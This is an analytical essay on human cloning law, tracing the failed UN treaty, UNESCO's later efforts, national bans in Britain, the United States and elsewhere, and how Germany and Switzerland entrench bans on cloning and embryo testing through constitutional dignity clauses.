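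Delegates disagreed most about human dignity when they used it to decide the status of embryos. Nigeria's delegate called all cloning a direct assault on human dignity, while South Korea's thought therapeutic cloning would reaffirm it by relieving suffering. The President's Council on Bioethics had divided along similar lines, but it had considered cloning to produce children separately from cloning for research, which supporters of a total ban at the United Nations would not do.

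### How the shared aim was lost

Both sides preferred a ban on reproductive cloning to no ban, if nothing else was at stake. But states that wanted a total ban preferred no treaty to one that covered only reproductive cloning, and states that allowed cloning research preferred no treaty to one that banned the research too. Supporters of a total ban could also use the shared aim in bargaining. If they had accepted a separate treaty on reproductive cloning, they would have lost their best means of pressing other governments to restrict research.

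Supporters of the total ban had a principled reason to reject a narrow treaty, even though it would have left them free to forbid research cloning at home. If a cloned embryo has full human worth, a treaty should not forbid placing it in a womb while allowing scientists to destroy it. The total-ban side also refused a suggestion to borrow from the Council of Europe's 1998 cloning protocol, which lets each country define "human being". Costa Rica's delegate blamed the disagreement on a small group of states that rejected any reference to human life.

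Three lawyers based in the United States had proposed a different scope early on. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) published their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, which participants at a Boston University conference had discussed in September 2001. It would have banned reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes, and made both international crimes. Countries might also address research cloning, perhaps with a moratorium.

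Annas and colleagues also suggested that a country might permit research cloning but keep cloned embryos from reaching a womb by forbidding anyone to freeze them and forbidding fertility doctors to make or possess them. This answers the practical argument for a total ban, though not the moral one. Gregory Stock, an advocate of genetic enhancement, objected that a treaty against inheritable changes would be unenforceable because every country would have an economic incentive to break it. His objection is weaker for cloning, which has attracted far fewer customers than he expected for enhancement.

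### Attempts to reopen the question

In *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*, Tobin, Kuppuswamy and colleagues (2007) at the United Nations University counted more than fifty countries that had legislated against reproductive cloning and none that had legislated to allow it. They saw this as strong evidence for a rule of customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to.

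That conclusion may be too strong. Fifty countries were little more than a quarter of the UN's membership, and no state yet had a workable cloning technique to give up. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* quotes a warning from Brendan Tobin himself that without an international ban, the International Court of Justice could find reproductive cloning legal in some countries. According to the report, the most politically viable option was a binding ban on cloning children that left each country free to permit strictly controlled research. This was close to what Belgium and its allies had proposed in 2003.

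Tobin also predicted that without a ban it was "just a matter of time" before cloned people were born, and that governments would then have to protect them from prejudice and abuse. No treaty banning reproductive cloning followed, and Greely knew of no cloned child in 2020. The prediction could still come true, but Tobin underestimated the obstacles other than law.

UNESCO's bioethics committee, a body of independent experts, considered the university's report in 2008. In the *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008), four committee members recommended a binding convention against reproductive cloning that would not cover other embryo research. They thought arguing about the embryo's status left "no room for achieving consensus". They also criticised the university's report for overlooking new ways of turning body cells into stem cells, which might one day make reproductive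 cloning possible without starting from an embryo.

Government representatives feared a repeat of the earlier quarrel. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, reports that the working group decided in 2009 that a convention would be premature, but called for a convention or a moratorium in 2010. Germany and Brazil preferred to leave things as they were. One expert asked why they thought a treaty was premature in 2010 when they had thought one timely in 2001.

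By 2011 the experts on UNESCO's committee were divided. Some doubted there was much hope while governments disagreed, and some were no longer convinced by one of the main moral arguments against cloning, that people would treat a clone's life as fixed by its genes. The chairman refused to hold a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus, which, Langlois points out, gave every member a veto. UNESCO then dropped the subject. A vote might have led to a UNESCO recommendation, but probably not to a treaty, since governments would still have had to negotiate and ratify one.

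In 2015 the committee again recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and this time the government representatives welcomed its advice. Langlois suggests that the cloning of human embryos in 2013 may have made the danger seem more real. Yet UNESCO did not begin drafting the ban, and its bioethics programme for 2016 and 2017 did not mention human cloning.

### Effects on national law

There is no clear example of a state changing its law because of the Declaration. The British, Indian, Japanese and South Korean delegates said at the time that it would not affect their policies. Hungary voted in favour partly because the text matched obligations it already had. Algeria, which abstained, prohibited all cloning in a research law of February 2008, but the date alone does not show that the Declaration influenced the law.

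Some of the Declaration's supporters did not follow its stricter reading. Australia voted for it in March 2005, but in December 2006 it amended its law to let scientists create cloned embryos under licence. It kept a penalty of fifteen years in prison for placing a cloned embryo in a womb. The United States had urged other countries to legislate, but in late 2007 it still had no national ban even on reproductive cloning.

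The Declaration is therefore a symbolic ban. As with other cloning bans, the lack of known cloned children is poor evidence that it held. It has not eroded, since nobody has amended it, but its text already included the kind of latitude that legislators usually add later through exceptions. Scientists can hardly evade it, because no binding international rule applies to those who clone embryos where national law allows it.

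Costa Rica's ambassador claimed "undeniable moral and political authority" for the Declaration, and it may have strengthened opposition to cloning in ways not reflected in national laws. But UNESCO's working groups repeatedly found that governments without a cloning law needed clear guidance, and the Declaration did not make clear whether they should permit research. It also made a later compromise harder. UNESCO's bioethics programme had preferred declarations to treaties because they are usually quicker to draft and more likely to win consensus. Langlois notes that this option was unavailable for cloning because a declaration already existed.

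## National bans on reproductive cloning

No treaty followed the Declaration of 2005, so the law on cloning children still differs from country to country. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* reported an early UNESCO count that found bans in fewer than 30 of 191 states. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, which seems to date from the mid-2000s, puts the number at about 46. United Nations University researchers counted more than fifty in 2007, and nobody appears to have published a more careful count since. The number is probably higher today. China, for example, made it a crime in 2021 to implant a cloned human embryo.

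These totals are rough because people disagree about what to count. In *Variations and voids*, Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) surveyed thirty countries and found no legislation in seven, but warned that a country without a statute may still regulate cloning in other ways. Their country table lists only guidelines for India, a constitutional clause that might apply for Ireland, and a moratorium for Israel. But the Center for Genetics and Society lists India and Israel as having passed bans.

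Most countries have no law specifically on reproductive cloning, even by a generous count of those that do. The Council of Europe's cloning protocol is a binding treaty, but Langlois found that only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it by 2017.

Penalties for reproductive cloning vary widely. Germany's maximum is five years in prison. Slovakia's is eight, according to *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction*, and Australia's is fifteen. In France, where cloning a child has been classed as a crime against the human species since 2004, the maximum is thirty.

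### The British emergency Act

The UK government believed it had a ban on reproductive cloning until a court examined the wording of the law. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but in the method used to create Dolly the sheep, no sperm fertilises the egg. The fertility regulator held that cloning needed a licence anyway and announced that it would not issue one for treatment. According to *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*, a report on stem cells by the Chief Medical Officer in 2000 assumed that the Act covered cloned embryos, and the government proceeded on the same assumption.

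Bruno Quintavalle then went to court for the Pro-Life Alliance to argue that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. The Alliance opposed cloning and wanted a victory that would force Parliament to legislate. In November 2001 the High Court agreed with Quintavalle, so no British statute stopped a doctor from placing a cloned embryo in a woman.

Parliament closed the gap in under three weeks with the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law on 4 December 2001. The Act made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". It contained no statement about dignity or safety and did not restrict research cloning. Opponents of research cloning could block a narrow ban at the United Nations by withholding their votes, but they could not do so in Britain because the government had a large majority in the House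 of Commons.

The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in January 2002, and in 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along. The judges reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate every human embryo outside the body and mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to create one. In 2009 a broader rule replaced the emergency Act. Under it, doctors may place only a "permitted" embryo in a woman, and that embryo must come from an egg and a sperm. The statutory ban therefore became stricter over time rather than eroding.

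### The American patchwork

The United States has no federal ban. After Dolly, members of Congress from both parties introduced several bills, but The New Atlantis' *Part Four* records that none became law. The House of Representatives came closest on 27 February 2003, when it passed a bill against all human cloning that would also have prohibited importing any product derived from a cloned embryo. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the House rejected a substitute that would have imposed a ten-year ban on reproductive cloning only. The Senate never passed the broader bill. As at the United Nations, nearly everyone involved opposed cloning children, but they could not agree on whether to allow cloning for research.

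Without a statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has claimed the power to stop cloning. It announced in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a child would need its permission, as for an experimental drug, and that it would not give permission while safety questions remained. It relied on this authority against the Raëlians. Lawyers have questioned whether a cloned embryo is really a drug or a biological product, and no court seems to have decided the point. The agency's authority over human cells in general looks secure. Foong (2026), in *At last*, reports that the FDA won a permanent injunction against a Californian group of stem cell clinics after a long legal fight, though that case was about treatments for patients.

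The FDA's claim of authority over human cloning amounts to a ban based on risk. The agency judges whether products are safe and effective, so it would have little ground for refusing a cloning method that was both. Any American ban that could remain in force if cloning became safe has to come from the states.

A 2015 survey, The New Atlantis' *Appendix*, counted 17 states that prohibit cloning to produce children. Seven of them, including Michigan and Virginia, also prohibit research cloning, while the other ten, including California and Massachusetts, allow it. The survey calls most of the laws in those ten states "clone-and-kill" laws, because scientists who make a cloned embryo must destroy it or keep it frozen forever. This helps explain why opponents of research cloning did not see a federal ban on reproductive cloning alone as even a partial victory.

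State laws vary in strength. Missouri put its ban in its constitution in 2006. Massachusetts prohibits "reproductive cloning" without defining it. Indiana can revoke the licence of a hospital that takes part in cloning, but a private clinic may face no penalty. Louisiana's 1999 ban expired in 2003 when legislators failed to renew it. Rhode Island's expired in 2010, and the state later passed another. Florida and New York have never prohibited cloning a child.

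Many people believe that the United States has a nationwide ban on reproductive cloning. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice*, an academic article about new forms of reproduction, cites the Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003 as if it were in force, though the bill died in the Senate. If fertility doctors make the same mistake, the bill may have deterred some of them anyway.

### Announcements and results

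The people who announced that they would clone a child were separate from those learning how to do it. One of the first was Richard Seed, a physicist, and Greely could find no sign that he had done anything beyond giving interviews. Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, who worked in fertility medicine, promised a cloned baby within two years. Each later said that he had started clonal pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. Zavos was still talking about his efforts in 2008, though he drew little attention by then. Bobby Vaughn interviewed him in 2020. When Vaughn published the conversation in 2026 as *The Father of Human Cloning Speaks Out*, he remarked that the public had hardly discussed the subject for about sixteen years.

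A simple genetic test could have settled Clonaid's claim to have produced a cloned girl, because a clone's nuclear DNA matches that of the person it was cloned from. Bernard Siegel, a Florida lawyer, tried to have a guardian appointed for her, which might have led to a test, but none took place. Clonaid would have had every reason to want that proof if the child were real.

Scientists, meanwhile, could not get cloned human embryos to survive for even a week. Eggs given a new nucleus divided a few times and died. In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk seemed to have solved the problem when he reported stem cells from cloned human embryos. The next year he claimed eleven stem cell lines from only 185 eggs. That efficiency would have made cloning practical for medicine and perhaps for fertility clinics, but by December 2005 investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent.

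Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon made slower progress. It used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone monkey embryos and obtained stem cells from some of the embryos in 2007, but it never produced a baby monkey. In 2013 the group cloned human embryos, and adding caffeine to the culture medium helped them live long enough to yield stem cells. Other laboratories soon repeated the result. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy with the human embryos.

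Qiang Sun, Zhen Liu and their colleagues produced the two cloned monkeys reported in January 2018. About 80 embryos led to six pregnancies, four of which failed. The nuclei came from fetal cells. Older cells are harder to reset, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to copy a particular adult.

The same group reported a cloned rhesus monkey in *Nature Communications* in January 2024. Cloned embryos often die because the cells that should form the placenta develop badly. The researchers therefore took the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which become the body, and put them inside the outer layer of an embryo made by fertilisation. They began with 113 cloned embryos, transferred 11 and got one healthy male, who was more than three years old when the paper appeared. The technique may make cloning more reliable, but it uses up a second embryo. British law would prohibit it even if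 someone argued that the combined embryo was partly a product of fertilisation, because a permitted embryo may not contain cells from another embryo.

Despite these figures, Takala and Häyry are optimistic about safety. They cite a 2020 study that found no developmental abnormalities in cloned macaques, and they expect cloning to become safe enough to test in humans eventually. But the health of the survivors is only part of safety. A woman carrying a cloned pregnancy would also want to know how often such pregnancies fail, and in monkeys most still do.

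### Why nobody has tried

Greely's puzzle is about timing as well as geography. Most of the bans were already in place when Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid made their announcements, and he notes that the laws have changed little since. Over the same years cloning went from impossible to difficult. The announcements came despite the bans, which suggests that law was not the main obstacle. Technical failure does not seem to have been the main obstacle either, because the announcements stopped instead of becoming more common after 2013.

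Failure rates are still the best explanation for the absence of *births*. Before 2013 nobody knew how to grow a cloned human embryo to the stage at which it could implant, so Antinori and Zavos almost certainly had nothing to offer their patients. Even now, if humans responded as the monkeys of 2018 did, a clinic would need around forty embryos, and at least as many eggs, for each child. It would also need many egg donors and several women willing to risk a miscarriage, which would be hard to keep secret. However, even worse odds did not discourage people from promising to clone a child around 2001.

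Mitalipov's case counts against an explanation based on law alone. According to The New Atlantis, Oregon has no law against human cloning, either for research or to produce children. The first team to show that it could clone human embryos therefore worked in a place with no statute against transferring one to a womb. The FDA's claim of authority over cloning did apply there, and his university would surely have stopped him from attempting a transfer, as very probably would his profession.

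Scientists condemned reproductive cloning early and almost unanimously. Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* that 63 science academies wanted a worldwide ban, though they also wanted to keep research cloning legal. The Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Opposed* quotes a statement by forty Nobel laureates that "no responsible scientist supports the cloning of a human being". It also quotes Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch as saying they would never favour copying a person. Unlike the other theories, this stigma explains why only people without the necessary skill tried to clone a human. An outsider with no reputation to protect can ignore the academies, but cannot easily hire anyone who knows how to do the work.

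The bans probably add to the stigma around reproductive cloning, but stigma does not deter everyone. He Jiankui edited human embryos despite a similar consensus against it.

Weak demand is harder to assess. Companies sell cloned dogs, and the world's best polo team has played on cloned ponies for years, so some people will pay for a copy of an animal they valued. Greely describes these markets as modest but large enough to keep the firms in business. Infertile couples have better alternatives to cloning than they once did, including donated eggs or sperm. Most people may also have understood that a clone would be a new person, which Greely would like to believe but doubts.

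The last candidate explanation is the arrival of induced pluripotent stem cells, which are reprogrammed body cells that took over most of the medical purpose of research cloning. Shinya Yamanaka made them from mouse cells in 2006, and he and James Thomson separately made them from human cells in 2007. They drew money and talent away from work on cloned embryos, which made it less likely that someone trying to clone a person could borrow a method perfected for medicine. But the skill did not disappear, since researchers reported cloned human embryos in 2013 and cloned monkeys in 2018.

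They may even satisfy some of the egocentric billionaires whom Greely expected to want clones. In July 2026 Bryan Johnson, a wealthy entrepreneur known for trying to avoid ageing, described a "baby" clone of himself in a petri dish. *Everything We Know About Bryan Johnson's 'Clone'* (Prada, 2026) reports that experts thought he was probably talking about reprogrammed stem cells. If so, Johnson settled for cells even though he could afford a clone and apparently wanted one.

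Some of these explanations could be tested. The lapsed laws in Louisiana and Rhode Island are a natural experiment, and no cloner is known to have moved to either state. This is weak evidence about the effect of bans, because nobody could have cloned a child in 2003 or 2010 and the FDA claimed authority throughout. A ban that lapsed now, in a country without such an agency, would be more informative. Fertility clinics could also report, in confidence, how many patients ask about cloning and why doctors turn them away. If hardly anyone asks, the explanation is low demand, but if many ask and doctors mention prison, the bans are deterring doctors.

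Better results in monkeys would also help show why no clinic offers human cloning. If cloning primates became about as reliable as in vitro fertilisation and there were still no clinics offering human cloning in the many countries without a ban, neither failure rates nor local law could be the reason. That would leave stigma and weak demand. If clinics opened in those countries but not elsewhere, the bans would deserve more credit than the evidence now gives them. On current evidence, technical difficulty and professional stigma probably account for most of the absence, with law reinforcing the stigma.

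### Cloned bodies and old wording

Since 2025, scientists and investors have discussed growing human bodies that nobody would raise as children. In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025) consider using stem cells to grow "bodyoids", bodies that could never be conscious or perceive anything. They say bodyoids could supply organs for transplant and replace some research animals, but call the ethical concerns substantial, especially for human bodyoids.

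R3 Bio, a company in Richmond, California, attracted more alarm. In March 2026 it announced it was raising money for monkey "organ sacks" without sentience as an alternative to animal testing. MIT Technology Review then reported that its founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched brainless human clones as replacement bodies for ageing people. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* reports that the company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", although a co-founder, Alice Gilman, said the team reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions" about them. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) reproduces a later statement from the company's website, which describes its work as microscopic structures in cell culture, without live primates. Improbable Research pointed out that the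 statement does not deny the reports.

There is no evidence that R3 Bio has made a cloned human embryo. José Cibelli, a researcher who tried to clone human embryos in the early 2000s, listed illegality, safety and the lack of an artificial womb among the obstacles. Without an artificial womb, somebody would have to persuade a woman to carry a fetus that had been deliberately made abnormal.

California's ban would probably apply to someone who cloned a human fetus without a brain to harvest its organs. The state's law defines reproductive cloning as creating a human fetus "substantially genetically identical to a previously born human being", so the offence does not depend on a birth or on the presence of a brain. British law and the laws of Illinois and Missouri would apply once the embryo was transferred to a womb. New Jersey's law might not apply. It defines cloning as cultivating a cell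 through the embryo, fetal and newborn stages into a new individual, and a company that removed the organs before birth could argue that the clone never reached the newborn stage.

The wording of the bans fits this case better than the reasons behind them do. A body that could never be conscious would not suffer from its parents' expectations or from comparison with the person it was cloned from, so the objections that concern a cloned child do not apply. The remaining objections are to making a human organism in order to use it, which divided governments over research cloning, and to using a woman's pregnancy as a production process.

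Newer methods may not involve nuclear transfer, and Langlois observed that most national laws mention that technique specifically and so fail to cover later ones. Jacob Hanna, a stem cell biologist, makes models of human embryos directly from stem cells. MIT Technology Review's *The astonishing embryo models of Jacob Hanna* (2025) reports that Renewal Bio, a company built on his research, has spoken of growing these models to at least 28 days. A model made from a patient's reprogrammed cells would have the patient's genome, as a clone would. McKay's *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* (2026) notes that no American law settles when such a model becomes an embryo.

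A Connecticut law may cover these models by accident. It prohibits making a living person's complete set of genetic material develop beyond the start of gastrulation, the stage in the third week when an embryo forms its three basic layers of tissue. The New Atlantis found this definition bizarre. Yet because it refers to genetic material and a stage of development, and does not mention eggs, wombs or nuclear transfer, it could cover a 28-day model of a living patient.

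Laws that permit only the products of fertilisation have the opposite weakness. Scientists are trying to grow eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, and one person might eventually supply both. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* points out that Australia and Singapore exempt embryos formed from a human egg and sperm, so their cloning bans would not apply to such embryos. Australia forbids embryos with genetic material from more than two people but has no rule against using only one. The child would not be a clone, because forming eggs and sperm reshuffles a person's genes, but it would have a single genetic parent and a high risk of inherited disease.

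## Dignity in the constitutional law of Germany, Switzerland and the European Union

Most cloning bans are ordinary statutes, but some European countries have tried to make repeal harder. Germany made the principle of human dignity unamendable but left the particular bans to statute. Switzerland wrote a list of forbidden acts into its constitution. European governments also signed treaties that protect dignity and ban cloning.

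### Germany's unamendable principle

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, begins "Human dignity shall be inviolable" and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 79(3), which lawyers call the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 1.

The Basic Law does not mention cloning or embryos. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, regulated both in the *Act for Protection of Embryos* (Federal Law Gazette, 1990), a criminal statute that a simple majority can amend. Under the Act, anyone who transfers one woman's unfertilised egg into another woman faces up to three years in prison. The same penalty applies to fertilising an egg for any purpose other than making the woman it came from pregnant, which rules out creating embryos for research as well as egg donation. Other sections prohibit cloning and changing the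 human germ line.

The cloning section predates the news about Dolly by more than six years. It punishes anyone who artificially produces an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus, or a living or dead person. Dolly raised a doubt about this wording, as she did about the British Act of the same year. A cloned embryo gets its mitochondrial DNA from the egg, so a defendant could argue that its genetic information is not quite the same. In March 1997 the Bundestag asked whether the law needed changing, and the federal government (Bundesregierung) answered in June 1998 with its *Bericht zur Frage eines gesetzgeberischen Handlungsbedarfs beim Embryonenschutzgesetz*. Parliament left the section as it was. Lawyers still disagree about the "same genetic information" test, and no known prosecution has settled the dispute. *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany*,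 from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, refers readers to a 2014 paper on it by the German Ethics Council.

### What changed while Article 1 stayed the same

Most lawyers had assumed that Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 prohibited preimplantation diagnosis, which means testing an embryo's genes in the laboratory before a doctor transfers it to the womb. A Berlin doctor tested embryos for three couples at risk of passing on serious genetic defects, then reported himself to the prosecutors. In July 2010 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal court, acquitted him because the Act did not clearly forbid what he had done.

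Parliament had to respond or leave the practice largely unregulated. In July 2011, the Bundestag voted by 326 to 260 for the *Gesetz zur Regelung der Präimplantationsdiagnostik* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2011), which made embryo testing a crime with exceptions. Couples may use it if they face a high risk of a serious hereditary disease in the child, or of a stillbirth or miscarriage, and only after counselling and with the approval of an ethics committee. The new section weakened the ban that most people thought had existed, but it was stricter than the law as the court had just interpreted it. *Vorwort zur 2. Auflage*, the preface to a legal commentary on the Embryo Protection Act, says the criminal courts forced the legislature to make this change and that it otherwise left the Act alone.

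The rules on stem cells changed more openly. Scientists in Germany may not destroy embryos to obtain stem cells, but the Act of 1990 did not stop them from importing cells that others had obtained that way. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 banned imports in principle but allowed them for important research if the cells came from lines that existed on 1 January 2002. The cut-off date was meant to keep German demand from leading anyone to destroy embryos abroad. Researchers soon complained that these lines were contaminated and outdated, and in April 2008 the Bundestag voted 346 to 228 to move the date to 1 May 2007.

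The new cut-off date was also in the past, so supporters could argue that it still gave nobody a reason to destroy an embryo for German customers. That argument depends on suppliers believing that the date will not move again, and after 2008 a foreign laboratory had some reason to expect that new stem cell lines would eventually be legal in Germany. The Bundestag had not moved the date again by 2025, which strengthens the supporters' argument.

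The ban on egg donation is still in force. In April 2024 an expert commission appointed by the government concluded that parliament could legalise egg donation, provided the law protected donors and children. The governing coalition collapsed that November without legalising it. The Bundestag lobby register's entry for the *Bericht der Kommission zur reproduktiven Selbstbestimmung und Fortpflanzungsmedizin* shows that an association of German fertility centres was still seeking legalisation in July 2026. *Brosius-Gersdorf für Legalisierung von Eizellspenden* (2026) reports that the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf has also called for legalisation, pointing out that Germany has always allowed sperm donation.

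In 2025 the Social Democrats nominated Brosius-Gersdorf to the Federal Constitutional Court, whose interpretation of Article 1 is final. As a member of the 2024 commission, she had written that there were good reasons to think the guarantee of human dignity applies only from birth. Many conservative members of parliament refused to vote for her, partly over abortion, and she withdrew in August. Her opponents understood that different judges could change how Article 1 is interpreted, even though nobody can amend it. In its abortion rulings of 1975 and 1993, the Court held that unborn life in the womb has dignity. It has never decided whether an embryo in a laboratory dish does, so nobody knows how much of the Embryo Protection Act the Basic Law requires.

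### A rule that cannot be balanced

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* on hijacked aircraft shows how strict Article 1 is when it applies. Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003 in which an armed man in a small plane threatened to crash into a Frankfurt skyscraper. The Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Six people were able to challenge the law before any hijacking took place because they flew often enough for it to affect them.

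The judges held that the law was void because they read the constitution as barring the armed forces from using military weapons in disaster relief, and because the law violated human dignity. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them. If the state kills them to save people on the ground, it uses their deaths as a means and treats them as "mere objects" of a rescue operation.

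The Court then rejected each argument that might have justified the shooting, without asking how many people it would save. It called the idea that passengers accept the risk when they board an "entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live, and officials on the ground could seldom be sure that rescue was impossible. The state's duty to protect the people below did not justify the shooting either, because the state may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

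The judges did weigh harms and benefits for a plane with only attackers on board. They asked whether shooting it down would serve a sufficiently important aim, whether a less harmful measure would work, and whether the harm was proportionate. The law passed this test because the attackers had created the danger and could end it by turning away. Saving lives on the ground could therefore justify killing the hijackers but not the passengers.

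The obvious objection to such a rule is that it forbids the state to shoot down a plane carrying fifty people even if the fifty will die anyway and thousands of others will die with them. Its defenders answer that if a state may kill innocent people when the numbers are large enough, it may kill anyone given a good enough reason. The Court did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, or whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack threatened the existence of the state.

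In 2012, both panels of the Court sat together and relaxed the ruling about powers, allowing the armed forces to use military weapons in a disaster of catastrophic proportions, but the ban on killing innocent passengers remained. This is good evidence that a dignity rule can outlast an ordinary constitutional rule from the same judgment.

Article 1 does not protect the cloning ban equally well, because the judgment was about killing by the state. A person who cloned a child would probably be a private doctor, and the question would be whether the state had to stop him. The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished the state's duty to respect dignity from its duty to protect it, and said that public authorities usually have wide discretion over how to protect people from one another. For example, the Court's abortion case law recognises the dignity of the unborn, yet since 1995 the law has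 not punished abortion in the first twelve weeks if the woman has had counselling. Many German lawyers think reproductive cloning violates Article 1, and the Court might well agree, but it could still let parliament choose between prison and some milder means of prevention.

### Switzerland's list of forbidden acts

The Swiss list began with a popular initiative against the misuse of reproductive and genetic technology, which the magazine *Beobachter* launched in 1987. According to the Federal Office of Public Health's *Legislative projects regarding reproductive medicine*, the government and parliament responded with their own proposal, which a majority of voters and of cantons approved in 1992. That proposal is now Article 119 of the constitution.

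Article 119 of the Swiss constitution requires the federal government to protect human dignity, privacy and the family when it legislates. To that end, it bans "all forms of cloning", any interference with the genetic material of human reproductive cells and embryos, embryo donation, "all forms of surrogate motherhood" and trade in human reproductive material (Swiss Confederation, 1999). A Swiss judge can therefore decide whether cloning is allowed without a theory of dignity, and parliament could legalize it only if voters approved a constitutional amendment in a referendum.

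The article also used to limit how many embryos a clinic could make. Kirchenbund's *Kinder sucht man sich nicht aus* (2015), a statement by the federation of Swiss Protestant churches, quotes the old wording, which allowed only as many embryos as doctors could implant in the woman immediately, in practice three. A separate statute banned embryo testing, but repealing it would have achieved little, because doctors need more than three embryos to have a good chance of finding a healthy one.

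The government therefore asked voters to change the constitution first. On 14 June 2015 they replaced the old limit on embryos with a rule allowing as many as assisted reproduction requires. The change won 61.9 per cent of the vote and 18.5 of the 23 cantonal votes (Strasser 2019, *Präimplantationsdiagnostik nimmt die erste Hürde deutlich*). Opponents warned of designer babies and feared that people with disabilities would become less accepted. Supporters said it was unreasonable to make couples wait until pregnancy to test for a disease they knew they might pass on. Some who voted yes also thought the ban was pointless because couples could have the test abroad.

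Opponents then gathered 58,112 signatures to force a vote on the statute itself. Parliament had gone further than the government wanted by allowing tests for all chromosomal defects, and had set a new limit of twelve embryos per treatment cycle. On 5 June 2016, 62.4 per cent of voters approved the law, although 83 per cent of the newspaper advertisements about it had opposed it (Strasser 2020, *Volk bestätigt Ja zur Präimplantationsdiagnostik*). Choosing a child's sex and selecting an embryo as a tissue donor for a sick sibling remain illegal.

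The Swiss votes only partly support the idea that a referendum gives such a decision more authority than a vote in parliament. In a survey after the first vote, 42 per cent of respondents could not say what the proposal had been about. By the second vote that share had fallen to about a third, but the outcome was almost the same, which suggests that better information would not have changed it.

Egg donation is also illegal in Switzerland, but the constitution does not mention it. The ban is in Article 4 of the *Federal Act of 18 December 1998 on Medically Assisted Reproduction*, so parliament can lift it by amending the Act. In 2022 parliament instructed the government to legalise egg donation for married couples. In January 2025 the government agreed and proposed including unmarried couples too. The Bundesamt für Gesundheit's *Fortpflanzungsmedizingesetz* (2025) explains the change as equal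 treatment, since a couple can already get help if the man is infertile but not if the woman is. Swissinfo reports that the draft should go out for public consultation by the end of 2026.

The same reform would keep the bans on embryo donation and surrogacy, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Easing restrictions* (2025). Both bans are in the constitution, which may partly explain why they would stay, but many Swiss politicians also object more strongly to surrogacy than to egg donation. Swissinfo's *Alleinstehende Frauen sollen Zugang zu Fortpflanzungsmedizin haben* describes a proposal from all six groups in parliament to give single women access to fertility treatment. Its sponsors are willing to amend the constitution for this if necessary but want surrogacy to stay illegal, so the need for a referendum is not their reason for keeping the surrogacy ban.

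### Entrenching a principle or an act

Embryo testing allows a fair comparison between Germany and Switzerland because both eventually permitted it in limited cases. Germany changed its law about a year after the court ruling. Switzerland needed two referendums and about four years, from the government's bill in 2013 to the new law's entry into force in 2017. The limit named in the Swiss constitution delayed the change and made it very public, but did not prevent it. Neither country has changed its ban on cloning, which hardly any patients request. Which bans changed therefore probably depended more on demand than on how the bans were entrenched.

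A principle can cover cases its drafters never imagined, as when German judges applied Article 1 to hijacked aircraft. But someone has to decide what it forbids, and until a court does, an ordinary majority can change the specific bans. A named prohibition is clearer and needs much less interpretation, but it covers only what its drafters named. The Swiss parliament can therefore legalise egg donation without amending the constitution. A named prohibition may also fix a detail that medical advances make outdated. Swiss voters moved the limit on the number of embryos from the constitution to a statute, and less than ten years later the government proposed relaxing the new limit of twelve as well.

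Slovakia recently followed Switzerland in banning surrogacy in its constitution. Parliament passed the amendment on 26 September 2025 with 90 of 150 votes, exactly the three-fifths required, and it took effect on 1 November. In the same package, parliament recognised only two sexes and claimed national authority over cultural and ethical questions against EU law. A future government that wanted to permit surrogacy would also need 90 votes but, unlike in Switzerland, no referendum, so the Slovak ban is easier to remove.

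Writing a ban on a named act into the constitution also protects the ban from judges. In October 2025 Austria's constitutional court struck down a statutory ban on freezing eggs without a medical reason. Kosmo's *Eizellen einfrieren lassen* reports that the court considered a ban without exceptions a disproportionate interference with private life. The ban will lapse unless parliament passes new rules by 31 March 2027. If the ban had been in the constitution, the court could hardly have annulled it on this ground.

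### The Charter and the Oviedo Convention

Article 1 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares human dignity inviolable, in words close to the German ones. Article 3 prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, eugenic practices, especially those that aim to select people, and making the human body and its parts as such a source of financial gain. According to the Charter's official explanations, it neither authorises nor prohibits other forms of cloning. EU governments agreed in 2000 on the narrow cloning ban that the United Nations failed to adopt. The ban has been binding since December 2009.

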